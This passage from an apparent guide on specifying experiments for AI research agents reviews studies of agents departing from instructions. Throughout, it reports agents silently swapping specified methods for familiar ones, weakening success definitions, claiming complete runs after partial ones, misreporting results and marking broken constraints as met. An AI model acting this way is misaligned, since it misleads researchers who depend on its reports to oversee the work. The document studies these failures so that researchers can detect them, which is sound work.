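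The reason in item 2 is that a random split cannot answer the question. If the researcher had written that a random split "inflates accuracy somewhat", the agent might have decided that the time saved was worth the inaccuracy. The wording of the goal may matter for the same reason. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), agents had opened the relevant rule in 99% of 1,016 violations, and their most common reason for overriding it was the user's goal. An agent told to "build a probe that detects deception" could treat the family split as an obstacle to a high score. The question at the top of the specification can be answered by a measurement, so a low score also meets the goal.

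Item 3 forbids the random split, but item 2 matters more because it states what to do. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that some models stop following prohibitions before they stop following positive instructions. Over a long session, Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% to 33%, but it still included a required incident number every time. Three of the four models examined in this detail showed the pattern, and repeating the rules restored compliance. All the rules concerned formatting or wording, so the finding may not carry over to experimental methods, but pairing each prohibition with a positive instruction takes little effort.

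### Asking and proceeding

Item 8 is the instruction an agent is most likely to ignore. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested whether four coding agents followed the rules of open-source projects. The agents sometimes obeyed rules that added a step, such as disclosing AI use. Without further prompting, they never obeyed rules to refuse a job or leave a step to a person, although the second result comes from only nine or ten runs per agent.

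In AM-Bench, agents' questions were more useful for finishing a task than for following its constraints. Huang and colleagues estimated that answering the questions would have raised completion from 14% to 38% when the goal was missing, but compliance only from 5% to 9% when the constraints were missing. An agent without family labels can still run a random split, so it may never ask. The researcher can make the stop more reliable by adding a short script that ends the run with an error if labels are missing or a template appears in both sets.

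Asking about everything would also be a mistake. Some of McMillan's sessions with Claude Opus 4.7 ended with a question and no code, because nobody was there to answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) notes that unnecessary questions waste the user's effort and can fill the agent's context with irrelevant information. *CLEAT* (2026) found that agents that ask equally often can differ greatly in whether they ask at the right time.

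Under the specification, the agent therefore asks a question only when a wrong guess would change what the experiment measures. It makes smaller choices itself and discloses them. Disclosure does not repair a bad guess. In three of Wen and colleagues' four comparisons, reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than reports in which the agent noticed no omission, perhaps because the omissions agents noticed were the most serious ones. The researcher usually needs only to know which batch size the agent used, but a wrongly chosen random split leaves the research question unanswered even when the agent discloses it.

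A trial run can reveal misunderstandings before the full experiment. In a user study of *ZORO* (2026), a tool for enforcing written rules, programmers reused 56 rules across two tasks. The agent misapplied 13 in the first task, and after the programmers reworded those 13, it applied 12 correctly in the second. The tasks differed, so rewording may not explain all the improvement. For the probe, the researcher could run the agent on the training families alone, check which families it put in each set, and correct the specification.

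Rewording an instruction will not help if the agent cannot apply it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) describes poker-playing agents that followed a decision rule no more reliably when the prompt spelled it out. At least one of the models appeared to know the rule already but misapplied it.

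## When a familiar procedure displaces the specified one

The agent in the probe example could have split the transcripts by family, but it used a random split. It may have done so out of habit, because it has seen so many random splits. But familiar procedures are usually also easier and quicker, so it may have chosen the random split for that reason, or it may have forgotten the instruction or thought it mistaken. The cause matters because, if unfamiliarity alone leads agents to substitute, researchers should expect substitutions even in easy experiments with clear specifications.

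Controlled studies show that models can follow their defaults instead of explicit instructions, most often when the models are small and answer without reasoning first. Recent coding agents nearly always drop a default when nearby code or a written rule points to an equally easy alternative. Nobody has compared familiar and unfamiliar experiments of equal difficulty, so the effect of unfamiliarity itself is still uncertain.

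### Four attempts at automated research

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to turn a machine-learning idea into a finished paper with little human help. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the experiments, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, did most of the coding. Three attempts failed. The fourth, on detecting prompts that try to get round a model's safety training, led to a paper accepted by a conference for AI-written research.

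The coding agents often replaced what the instructions specified with something more common. In a project on Hanabi, a cooperative card game, the agent chose a well-known but unmaintained library for the game. The researchers told it to use a different one, but when an unrelated error came up later, the agent blamed the new library and went back to the old one. In the project on safety training, the instructions included handling the dataset's fields properly. The agent loaded a standard prompt and response, and at first ignored a separate field that gave the context of each request.

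Another case is a less clear example. An agent rewrote a TensorFlow baseline in PyTorch, but the prompt had mentioned modern machine-learning practice, and using PyTorch is a reasonable interpretation of that. The rewrite introduced several faults, including one that fed the model rewards of zero, and the baseline finished 95% below its published performance.

The clearest substitution was in a planning method. The specification called for training a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action, jointly with a search through a tree of possible action sequences. The agent's code was so slow that it completed less than 1% of the training steps in an hour and ran into the computing service's time limit. Claude Code then dropped the tree search and rewrote the training script as an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good they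 are. It called the new version "vastly more efficient" and said the change preserved the project's core idea. The method kept the name Stochastic-DTS, in which DTS stands for differentiable tree search, until the evaluating agent pointed out that the name no longer fitted.

Trehan and Chopra call it "implementation drift" when agents that meet technical difficulties move away from the specification towards simpler and more familiar solutions. Over a long run, such changes can accumulate into specification drift. This definition combines two causes, simplicity and familiarity. Actor-critic methods are common, but this one was also simpler and much faster than the tree search, so a time limit alone might have produced the same change. The Hanabi case is better evidence that agents default to what is familiar, because the agent gained nothing by returning to a library that had already failed.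 Trehan and Chopra did not count how often each problem occurred or run any controls, and their models date from 2025.

### Same input, two instructions

A more controlled test gives a model the same input twice, once with the standard instruction and once with a non-standard one. A model that gives the standard answer both times has reverted to its default.

The method goes back to *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which compared familiar tasks with counterfactual versions in which one of the usual rules had changed. For example, 27 + 15 is 42 in base 10 but 43 in base 9, so a model that answers 42 to the base-9 question has probably added in base 10. The language models tested did much worse on the counterfactual tasks than on the ordinary ones, though usually better than chance. GPT-4 usually passed a separate check of whether it understood the changed rule but still did worse on the counterfactual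 tasks, so misunderstanding the rule cannot explain the whole gap.

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei, Miao and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to instructions that go against habits models learn in training. Half of its 1,012 questions are in English and half in Chinese. One question asks for ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs. Others ask for code without comments, or for ten answers of which only five are correct. On the English questions, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 76%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct scored lowest, at 30%.

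Models that reasoned before answering usually did better. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54% in English and 71% in Chinese, while the version that answers directly scored 40% and 43%. The direct version ranked fifth on IFEval, a test of ordinary instructions, but fifteenth on the unusual ones, so a model that follows ordinary instructions well may not follow unusual ones.

These scores are hard to interpret as a measure of defaults. A model may fail from habit or from lack of ability, and the questions have no standard versions that would help separate the two. The benchmark also combines different skills. On the English questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 90% when it had to give some wrong answers on purpose, but 30% on questions with a hidden flaw, such as a multiple-choice question with no correct option. The model isn't told about the flaw, so these questions test whether it notices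 a problem more than whether it follows instructions.

### Reversion in small models

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, used the paired design on five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. For multiple-choice questions, the standard instruction was to choose the correct option, and the non-standard one was to choose an incorrect option. For classifying texts as positive or negative, the non-standard instruction was to give the opposite label. For arithmetic problems, it was to give twice the answer.

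They measured how often a model reverted to the standard answer, counting only questions that it had answered correctly under the standard instruction:

reversion rate = (correct answers under both instructions) ÷ (correct answers under the standard instruction)

If a model normally gets 80 questions right, and still gives the right answer to 60 of those when told to choose a wrong one, its reversion rate is 75%. The rate leaves out questions the model normally gets wrong, because otherwise a weak model could appear to follow the instruction just by making mistakes. The table gives the rates for one dataset of each type, averaged over three wordings of the instruction.

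| Model size (billions of parameters) | Choose a wrong option (RACE-Middle) | Give the opposite label (FinancialPhraseBank) | Double the answer (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96% | 98% | 61% |
| 2 | 98% | 94% | 22% |
| 4 | 81% | 33% | 20% |
| 9 | 25% | 57% | 5% |
| 27 | 4% | 2% | 18% |

The smallest models almost always gave the standard answer on the first two datasets, and the largest model rarely did. But the largest model reverted to it on 18% of the MultiArith problems, more often than the 9-billion-parameter model, although it solved 97% of them under the standard instruction. The two smallest models solved fewer than one in ten of these problems, so their MultiArith rates are based on few examples. Wording also mattered a great deal for mid-sized models. The 9-billion-parameter model's 57% had a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings.

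A high rate may not reflect habit alone, because the non-standard instruction requires the model to find the right answer and then change it. Farajidizaji and Raina switched off the models' reasoning mode and, for the first two tasks, read the answer from the first output token. A small model may be unable to do both steps at once. An agent that can reason at length before writing code has a better chance of following the instruction, as the results from *Inverse IFEval* also suggest.

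### User notes against written procedures

None of these tests shows whether a model would disclose the conflict. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) measured disclosure using 52 conflicts between stored notes about the user and skill documentation, the developer's written procedure for a task. In one, the note gives a manual command for clearing a cache, while the documentation requires an automated workflow. The note resembles a habit, but both sources are in the prompt, so the study does not test knowledge from training. It covers three models, with 8, 20 and 70 billion parameters.

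When the prompt has no rule about which source takes priority, following the note is not a deviation. Pandey therefore also tested a prompt that gave the documentation "absolute and total precedence". In conflicts about procedure, GPT-OSS-20B then followed the documentation in all runs with a clear outcome, Llama-3.3-70B in 92% of them, and Llama-3.1-8B in only 36%.

Across all versions, 89% of the 1,383 runs disclosed nothing about the contradiction. Most runs ended in a tool call, and 99% of those contained no text besides the call. An agent that has to write a report has a better opportunity to disclose the contradiction, so it may stay silent less often. Pandey also classified the text by searching for certain phrases, which could miss a disclosure worded differently.

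The priority rule had side effects. Out of about 155 runs in each condition, GPT-OSS-20B stopped to ask the user in 31 without the rule and 11 with it. When the user's note forbade an action that the documentation required, such as migrating a database, the model followed the documentation in 28% of runs without the rule and 90% with it. A researcher should therefore limit a priority rule to the choice it is meant to settle. Item 2 of the probe specification gives the family split priority over existing code, but does not tell the agent to put the specification above everything else.

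### Whether agents forget the instruction

An agent may also write the usual code because, after hours of work, it has forgotten what the researcher asked for. Trehan and Chopra saw something like this when agents made up settings for a baseline instead of looking them up in the plan.

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, tested this explanation with DriftBench, a benchmark of 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints, such as a limit on resources. A model writes a proposal and revises it over six turns while the user asks for more novelty, a stronger design or one more component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof has the model restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation, so that neither the question nor the answer acts as a reminder in the main one.

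The seven models restated the constraints almost perfectly, but their proposals often stopped meeting them. Kruthof counted how often a model restated the constraints correctly and still broke or stretched at least one. This rate ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, and from 42.1% to 98.7% with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but adherence fell under pressure with either judge.

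The Claude judge gave 91% of these cases the second-highest adherence score, meaning the proposal stretched a constraint without clearly violating it. Human raters were stricter and found an outright violation in 37% of the proposals they rated from the pressure condition, compared with 8% of those written in a single turn.

Reminders did not reliably help. When the conversation made the models review the brief after the second and fourth turns, the rate fell from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B but barely changed for Llama-3.3-70B. If forgetting had caused the problem, reminders should have removed most of it.

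DriftBench does not rule out forgetting in longer work. Its conversations filled at most 6.3% of the model's context window, whereas an agent may work on an experiment for days. The models also wrote proposals without running anything, and the user's requests made the constraints harder to meet. For example, adding a component makes it harder to stay within a budget, whether or not the component is familiar. DriftBench does show that a model can know a constraint and still break it, which fits the astrophysicists' finding that agents understood tasks better than they carried them out.

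The models' own checks did not help find the broken constraints. The prompts asked each model to include a checklist in its final proposal. The Claude judge marked 282 constraints as broken or stretched in proposals from the five commercial models. In their checklists, the models mentioned 229 of these, marked 223 as met and flagged none as broken. Item 9 of the probe specification asks the agent to report every difference from its instructions. The researcher still needs to check if the agent answers "none".

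### When agents give up their defaults

The experiments by Zhu and colleagues on web applications provide the best evidence that agents can depart from their defaults. Without code to copy, their agents chose the same version of a detail in 359 of 360 runs, but they gave up these defaults to match existing code.

The agents were selective about which existing code they copied. The application had three files that handled tasks and three similar files that handled projects, and the agents were extending the task part. When all three task files used one version of a detail and all three project files used the other, agents followed the project files in only 13 of 360 runs. Zhu and colleagues read 45 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's logs for one such detail, whether an ID should be a number or text. The model had seen the project files in all 45, and in 22 it discussed the conflict before following the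 task files.

In real software projects, agents sometimes kept to their defaults even when the existing code did something different. In one project, the researchers rewrote the relevant code so that every response had an outer wrapper. Sonnet left the wrapper out in all 30 of its runs, while gpt-6-sol included it in all 30. A written rule was more dependable than example code. In four real projects whose code had no wrappers, agents never added one without instructions. After the researchers put a rule in the project's instruction file, agents added the wrapper and passed the tests in 117 of 120 runs.

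These results suggest that recent agents use a default mainly when they lack better guidance. But both versions of each detail were familiar, as programmers write IDs both as numbers and as text, and neither version was harder or gave a better result. The task also told the agents to follow existing conventions. A researcher who specifies an unusual experiment may be asking for something the agent has never seen.

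### A matched test

The probe experiment could directly test the effect of unfamiliarity. Suppose the agent has to scale the activations before it trains the probe. One specification uses the standard method, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The other uses a sensible but unusual method, subtracting the median and dividing by the distance between the 20th and 80th percentiles. Each method takes a couple of lines of code and a few seconds to run, and the researcher picks data on which both give about the same accuracy, so the agent gains nothing by switching.

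The researcher first runs the agent 100 times with no scaling instruction. The agent scales the data using the mean and standard deviation in 93 runs, confirming that this is its default. The researcher then asks it to implement each method in isolation and test it on a small table of numbers. It succeeds in all 100 attempts with the usual method and 99 of 100 with the unusual one, so lack of ability should cause hardly any substitutions. Like the check in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, this test separates understanding an instruction from following it.

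The agent then runs the whole experiment 100 times with each specification. An auditor reads the code to see which method the agent used, and reads the report to see whether the agent disclosed any change. The invented results are:

| Specified method | Faithful | Disclosed substitution | Silent substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 96 | 2 | 2 |
| Median and percentiles | 78 | 7 | 15 |

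The agent replaced the usual method in 4% of runs and the unusual method in 22%, a difference of 18 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 9 to 27). A researcher who relied on the reports would have missed 15 of the 22 substitutions for the unusual method. Rates of 4% and 5% would have given little reason to blame unfamiliarity for substitutions in other experiments.

The agent might have thought the 20th and 80th percentiles were a mistake, because software libraries more often use the 25th and 75th. The researcher could test this by marking the choice as deliberate in half of the runs. If the substitutions disappeared in those runs, the agent had probably been trying to correct what it thought was an error.

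Another pair of specifications could add the same obstacle to both methods, such as a fault in the code that loads the activations. Suppose the fault raised the substitution rate from 4% to 10% for the familiar method and from 5% to 40% for the unfamiliar one. Unfamiliarity would then matter mainly when something else had gone wrong, as it may have in the tree-search project.

The test would need many pairs of methods from several fields, because the two methods in any one pair could differ in some way that the researcher had overlooked. With an open-weight model, the researcher could also vary familiarity directly, by training one copy on documents in which percentile scaling is the norm. Both copies would then receive the same specification, but it would be unusual only for the copy without this training.

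### The closest existing studies

Zhu and colleagues matched the difficulty of their alternatives, but they did not include an unfamiliar one and did not score disclosure. Farajidizaji and Raina used unusual instructions, but these instructions added a step, and the models gave only short answers. Two other studies of agents come closer in some respects.

Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, pairs simulated worlds that obey well-known physical laws with worlds in which the law is slightly different. In one pair, gravity weakens with distance to the power 2 in the first world and 2.3 in the second. An agent based on Claude Code has to work out the law from measurements. In one run with an altered law of air resistance, the agent's analysis gave an exponent of about 1.54, close to the true value of 1.6, but the agent reported the familiar linear law, with an exponent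 of 1, because that law was simpler. The linear law still passed the tests of its predictions, so checking only predictive accuracy would not have revealed the error.

The agent still found the altered law of gravity in four of five runs, in one case by noticing that the orbit slowly rotated in a way the usual law could not explain. The study is unfinished, with 20 graded runs in altered worlds and only two in familiar ones, and Chauhan does not claim to have measured an effect of familiarity. An exponent of 2.3 may also be harder to find than an exponent of 2 for reasons other than familiarity. Because the agent had to discover a law, the study does not show how often it would disobey an explicit instruction.

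In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six agents the same 80 short programming problems in four obscure languages. Models solve nearly all of these problems in Python. In Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 64 and GPT-5.4 solved 79, but they often wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly. When the researchers prohibited this, the scores fell to 27 and 29.

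The detour was not a deviation, because the original instructions allowed it and the submitted programs were in the required language, but it shows how strongly agents can depend on a familiar tool for an unfamiliar job. If a specification ruled out the tool, an agent would have a good reason to break the rule. However, the researchers scored only whether the programs worked, not what the agents disclosed about their methods. Brainfuck is harder for anyone to write than Python, so the drops in score do not measure unfamiliarity alone. Whitespace, a language made of spaces, tabs and line breaks, is just as odd, yet three of the six agents solved all 80 problems in it.

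Sharma and colleagues also tried to help the weaker agents. Written advice based on the successful approach made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it. When the researchers also supplied a small library of working helper code that contained no solutions, Sonnet solved 64. GPT-5.4 mini improved from 5 to 53, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 4 to 7. When a step in an experiment is unfamiliar to the agent, giving it tested code may therefore help more than explaining the step at greater length.

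## What agents change when a run fails or runs short

Trehan and Chopra's agent gave up its tree search only after the training hit a time limit. Long experiments often run into obstacles like this, such as a graphics card running out of memory, a trained model failing to download, or training that would take days. The agent tends to treat the obstacle as a bug and edits the code until the program finishes. That is the right approach in most software work, but in an experiment some of the lines it edits define what the experiment measures.

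Suppose the agent in the probe experiment saves the layer-16 activations for every token (a word or part of a word) in all 2,000 transcripts. With 1,000 tokens per transcript, 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number, this takes about 16 gigabytes, and the program crashes. The agent could stop the crash by keeping only 500 transcripts, which need 4 gigabytes, but that would change the experiment. The specification requires only an average over each final reply, so the agent could instead keep the experiment the same by computing the averages as it goes and storing 16 megabytes.

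*The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with AI, describes a real case in which an agent concluded from a memory error that a method "doesn't scale". The program was building a large matrix it did not need. Once the agent replaced the matrix, the method ran and beat the baseline. The guide's rule is to treat a crash as a bug, not as evidence against the method.

*Agon* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating research agents, reports the same misdiagnosis. When a bug makes a training loop time out, the coding agent concludes that the method is too slow and substitutes a simpler one without telling the agent that planned the experiment. Sometimes the agents change the target instead. In one case, a success rate jumped from zero to 100% because an agent had quietly weakened the definition of success. *Agon* does not count how often any of this happened.

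An agent may also fix a reported error but leave another that it cannot see. Nguyen and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-4o read an error about an incompatible library, corrected the version and got the software working. In another run, an agent was translating an analysis from R to Python when the code crashed because the variable `data_clean` did not exist. Debugging resolved the crash, but the replication was still wrong, and no error message revealed it.

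### Four requirements for a valid reproduction

A program that finishes without an error returns exit code 0. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, argue that this is far too weak a test of an experiment. They set four requirements for a valid reproduction:

1. The code contains the method that the paper describes.
2. The data, preprocessing, training and baselines stay relevant to the original experiment.
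3. The experiment can test the paper's central claim with the computing power available.
4. The results are valid evidence for or against that claim.

In their notation, a task consists of a set of constraints *C* from the paper, the data *D* and a resource budget *R*. An agent's program *P* can finish cleanly and still violate a constraint:

Exit(*P*(*D*)) = 0, but *P* ⊭ *c* for some *c* in *C*

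The symbol ⊭ means "does not satisfy". If *c* requires at least 50,000 training examples and the agent cuts the data to 5,000 to save memory, the program returns 0 and violates *c*.

Yu and colleagues built a system called ABE-Ralph to enforce such constraints. It starts from a contract for each paper. The contract for DPR, a method of finding passages that answer a question, lists two datasets, a baseline (the keyword search BM25) and the claim that DPR beats BM25. It sets DPR's expected score on one measure of retrieval at 0.78, with an accepted range of 0.73 to 0.80. It also lists failure conditions and a budget of 18 hours on a laptop GPU with 8 GB of memory. The system then has Claude find the real datasets and existing code, plan the program, try it on five to ten examples, run the experiment and write a report.

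Three checks follow. The quantitative check compares the method's score *m* and the baseline's score *b* with the published scores *m*\* and *b*\*:

sign(*m* − *b*) = sign(*m*\* − *b*\*) and |*m* − *m*\*| / |*m*\*| ≤ ε

The method must beat the baseline if it did in the paper, and its score must fall within a tolerance ε of the published one. In the semantic check, a language model acting as a senior reviewer judges whether the experiment supports the paper's claims. The structural check parses the code and looks for the components marked as critical in the contract.

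The procedures in the paper's appendix are weaker than these definitions. The quantitative check only confirms that the results file has an entry for each dataset and for the target method. The reviewer receives the claims and the agent's report but not the code or logs, so it could easily miss a change that the report leaves out. The structural check searches the main program for each component, so it could pass one that the final pipeline bypasses, as happened to the molecular layer in Yan and colleagues' study. The DPR contract marks no components as critical, so this check has nothing to search for there.

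### Faults in thirty runs

Yu and colleagues tested ABE-Ralph on 30 well-known methods from 12 areas of machine learning. They report an execution rate of 93%, but only 13 of the 30 runs (43%) were free of the faults they looked for. The other 17 each had at least one of five kinds of fault.

| Fault | Example | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete execution: the agent stops early but claims a full test | It ran 4 of 12 planned conditions for DDIM, an image generator | 16 |
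| Silent protocol degradation: the agent changes the data, training or setup without permission | After a download error, it skipped the trained checkpoint of PEGASUS, a text summariser, and trained from scratch | 6 |
| Method integrity collapse: the agent omits the core method or replaces it with something trivial | It replaced the text generator in RAG, which answers questions from retrieved documents, with exact string lookup | 5 |
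| Scale-driven conclusion inversion: the experiment is too small for the method's advantage to appear | With little data, an older type of network beat ViT, an image classifier | 4 |
| Quantitative key mismatch: the numbers appear under names that the checking software does not recognise | The results file used "acc" instead of "accuracy" | 2 |

The runs almost certainly used ABE-Ralph, since the appendix describes them as reproductions under that framework. Its workflow calls Claude at each step, though Yu and colleagues do not give the version. The counts therefore cover what went wrong when the agent had a contract, and do not measure how often an ordinary agent deviates. Yu and colleagues also gave Claude Code, without ABE-Ralph, instructions equivalent to the contracts. They report that it often bypassed parts of a network or reduced image resolution to get a program to finish, but they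 do not count these cases.

Some of the faults are not silent substitutions. A misnamed result is a formatting error. A reversed conclusion can come from following the contract, since the DPR contract calls for a reduced-scale experiment with smaller batches and fewer passes through the data. Of the five runs in which the method "collapsed", two had baselines that never ran and one had unstable training. Excluding those three leaves eight runs in which the agent may have changed the method or protocol. That count is uncertain because the software assigns faults by searching the verification results for phrases such as "from scratch", which could also appear in an honest disclosure.

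The paper's main text and appendix also contradict each other on some examples. For the RAG run, the main text describes the string lookup, but the appendix describes a generator that answered from memory when retrieval failed. The main text uses DPR as its example of misnamed results, but the appendix lists DPR as free of faults.

The clearest silent deviation was in an experiment on PPO, a method for training agents by trial and error. The experiment called for continuous control, in which a simulated robot sets the force at each joint. All nine continuous-control runs crashed, but the report still claimed success at continuous control based on CartPole, a simple game in which the only choices are to push left or right.

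Yu and colleagues also removed parts of ABE-Ralph to see which mattered most. The overall score fell from 44.2 by 5.5 points without the semantic part, 1.6 without the structural part and 0.7 without the quantitative part. They conclude that semantic checking does most to contain these faults. But the score combines the design, reliability, rigour and completeness of the work, and does not measure how many deviations each check caught. According to the appendix, they removed instructions from the working agent's prompts. For the structural part, they told the agent to skip the search for existing code and removed the guidance on writing code. The result suggests that the prompts for a deep audit improve the work. To measure detection, they would have to plant known deviations and count how many each check found.

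### Smaller batches and smaller images

Yu and colleagues illustrate a good repair with a memory error during training on 256 × 256 pixel images. An agent could shrink the images to 64 × 64, or process fewer images at once and use gradient accumulation.

Suppose the specification sets a batch size of 32, meaning that the network updates its weights after every 32 images, but only eight fit in memory. The gradient for an image shows how to change the weights to reduce the error on that image, and each update uses the average over the batch. The agent can process four groups of eight, keep each group's average gradient and update the weights once at the end:

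*g* = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + *g*₄) / 4

Apart from rounding, *g* is the same as the average over all 32 images, so the training is the same, though it usually takes longer.

If the agent instead sets the batch size to eight, the network updates four times as often using noisier gradient averages, and the specified learning rate may no longer be suitable. Yu and colleagues accept smaller groups if the agent accumulates their gradients, but they count an unreported cut in batch size as a protocol change.

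Shrinking the images also fixes the memory error, but it discards 94% of the pixels. A cell wall four pixels wide becomes one pixel wide, which changes the task for a network that outlines cells. If the network's score drops, the researcher cannot tell whether the method is poor or the images were too coarse.

Even gradient accumulation can change some experiments. DPR is trained to distinguish the right passage for a question from the passages that belong to other questions in the batch. Each question has at least 31 wrong passages to reject in a batch of 32, but may have only seven if the batch is split into groups of eight. That makes the task easier, and averaging the gradients does not restore the missing comparisons. Networks that normalise each image using the rest of its batch have a similar problem. The agent therefore has to check that the repair is harmless in the experiment it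 is running.

### Which changes an agent may make

Salunkhe and colleagues found this kind of checking in RECLAIM's better runs, where agents that patched a paper's code disclosed the patch and showed that it didn't change the graded computation. One agent ran out of memory in a paper's scoring program, so it rewrote the program and compared the new version with the original. On another paper, it replaced a package with a version it had not validated, and the auditor disqualified the run.

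*AutoSOTA* (2026) describes a system that tries to improve on published models. Its repair module follows a similar rule. It looks up known repairs before it improvises, and no repair may alter the scientific protocol. The faults it lists as routine include broken file paths, incompatible software versions and missing checkpoints. But the type of fault does not determine whether a repair is routine, as PEGASUS shows. Downloading the same checkpoint from another server would have left the experiment unchanged, while training from scratch changed it.

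The table below applies these principles to common obstacles. An agent may make a change without asking if the run still meets the specification. It must disclose any change that could plausibly affect the result, and ask before changing what the experiment measures or compares.

| Obstacle | May do alone | Must disclose | Must ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory runs out | Process smaller groups and accumulate gradients, after checking that the update is the same | Use a smaller batch, if the specification leaves batch size open | Shrink the images, drop data or use a smaller model |
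| A checkpoint will not download | Retry, or fetch the identical file from another server | Use a copy it cannot confirm is identical, after reproducing a published score with it | Use a different checkpoint or train from scratch |
| Training is too slow | Fix bugs and load the data faster | Use less precise arithmetic, after comparing short runs | Cut the data, training steps or repeats, or simplify the method |
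| A library will not install | Install the specified version another way | Use another version or rewrite a function, after comparing outputs | Use a library that implements a different procedure |
| Data is missing | Correct a file path | Leave out unreadable files, up to the limit in the specification | Create data, use another dataset or change the split |
| A baseline crashes | Repair it and run it again | Report the comparison as missing | Compare with an easier baseline |

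The researcher can decide some of the entries in the last column in advance. For the probe, the specification could say that if memory runs out and no repair works, the agent should use 100 transcripts from every family and report the change. The agent can then continue when the researcher is away, using a compromise the researcher chose. None of these studies tested whether agents would follow such a table.

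Some systems undo failed changes automatically. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes software that reverted 4 of 21 attempts in one run because the agent's new settings had exhausted the memory. Reverting suits a search for better settings, because the agent can drop an idea that fails. But when a researcher has specified the experiment, the setting that exhausts the memory may be the one they want to test.

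### Whether scarcity explains the changes

Yu and colleagues mainly blame limits on computing for the incomplete runs and silent protocol changes. If they are right, agents with plenty of time and money should deviate much less. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides a small test. In a "shadow evaluation", an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade its answer. The two questions were whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits through its weights, and how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data.

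For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and separate credits for GPUs, and it could check at any time how much of each was left. The agents overcame nearly every engineering obstacle themselves. One agent repaired four rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents also ignored explicit rules that they had acknowledged early on. The instructions called for 48 hours of exploration before any writing. The agent on the personality question planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods, but once it got some positive results from one, it dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. Only one agent used its paid credit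 for an outside reviewing tool, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit. One agent spent just over a third of its model budget and the other about 40%.

The exploration rule let a second agent end the phase early by judging it sufficient, so the page limit is a clearer case. Cutting a page would have taken very little time or money, so a shortage of either cannot explain why neither agent did it. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the lapses to "instruction drift", in which the agent loses track of its instructions as the harness condenses a long history. A fault in the harness also reset the session 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and each reset lost some context. Forgetting is therefore a more plausible explanation here than in DriftBench, where the conversations were short.

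Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular question with GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses and began to scale up a candidate only when little remained. Its experiments, like Claude's, were too small to support firm conclusions. GPT-5.6 Sol's were small partly because its own spending had left it short of money, but a lack of money cannot explain why Claude's were small.

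These runs gave agents open questions instead of detailed specifications, so they test whether agents follow process rules more than whether they run a given experiment faithfully. There were only three runs. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the two Claude agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in their papers. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case.

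Larger studies also provide evidence against a shortage of time or computing power as the main cause. Lee and colleagues set no time limit, yet 128 of the 135 submissions they received lacked adequate files or records, such as a plan written before the evaluation or a training log for each repeat. Across projects by the same agent, the correlation between running time and requirements met was −0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.14). The agents in RECLAIM left most of their computing budgets unused.

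How much time agents have affects what they cut. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes an agent that runs quick pilot experiments to choose between research ideas. Whether it had five minutes or 30, it usually saved time by using part of the data, training for fewer passes and validating on a single split, though it validated on several splits more often when it had 30. These cuts were legitimate because the agent only needed a rough comparison, and the prompt had suggested some of them.

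Agents can also break a rule by trying to train for longer than it allows. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, the researcher's instructions prohibited training for 100 passes through the data, but the agent tried it at least six times.

An obstacle can put pressure on an agent even when it has plenty of time left. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) lists resource scarcity and friction in the environment as separate sources of pressure. A larger budget does not fix a broken download, and agents often don't use the budget they have, so the researcher may gain more from finding obstacles early. *Agon* describes an agent that submitted a five-hour job and set an alarm for five hours later, although the code had crashed after five seconds. A short trial run would have exposed the crash while someone was still there to decide what to change. The trial has to use the full image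 and batch sizes, because a trial on five small examples can pass even if the real batch will not fit in memory.

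## Checking the finished run against the specification

Some checks for departures from the specification take much longer than others. Reading the agent's report takes minutes, and a script can compare its numbers with the output files almost as quickly. Reading the code may take an hour. A run log can contain hundreds of steps, and repeating the experiment can take as long as the original run. It makes sense to start with the quick checks, but they can easily miss a silent deviation.

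### Reading the report

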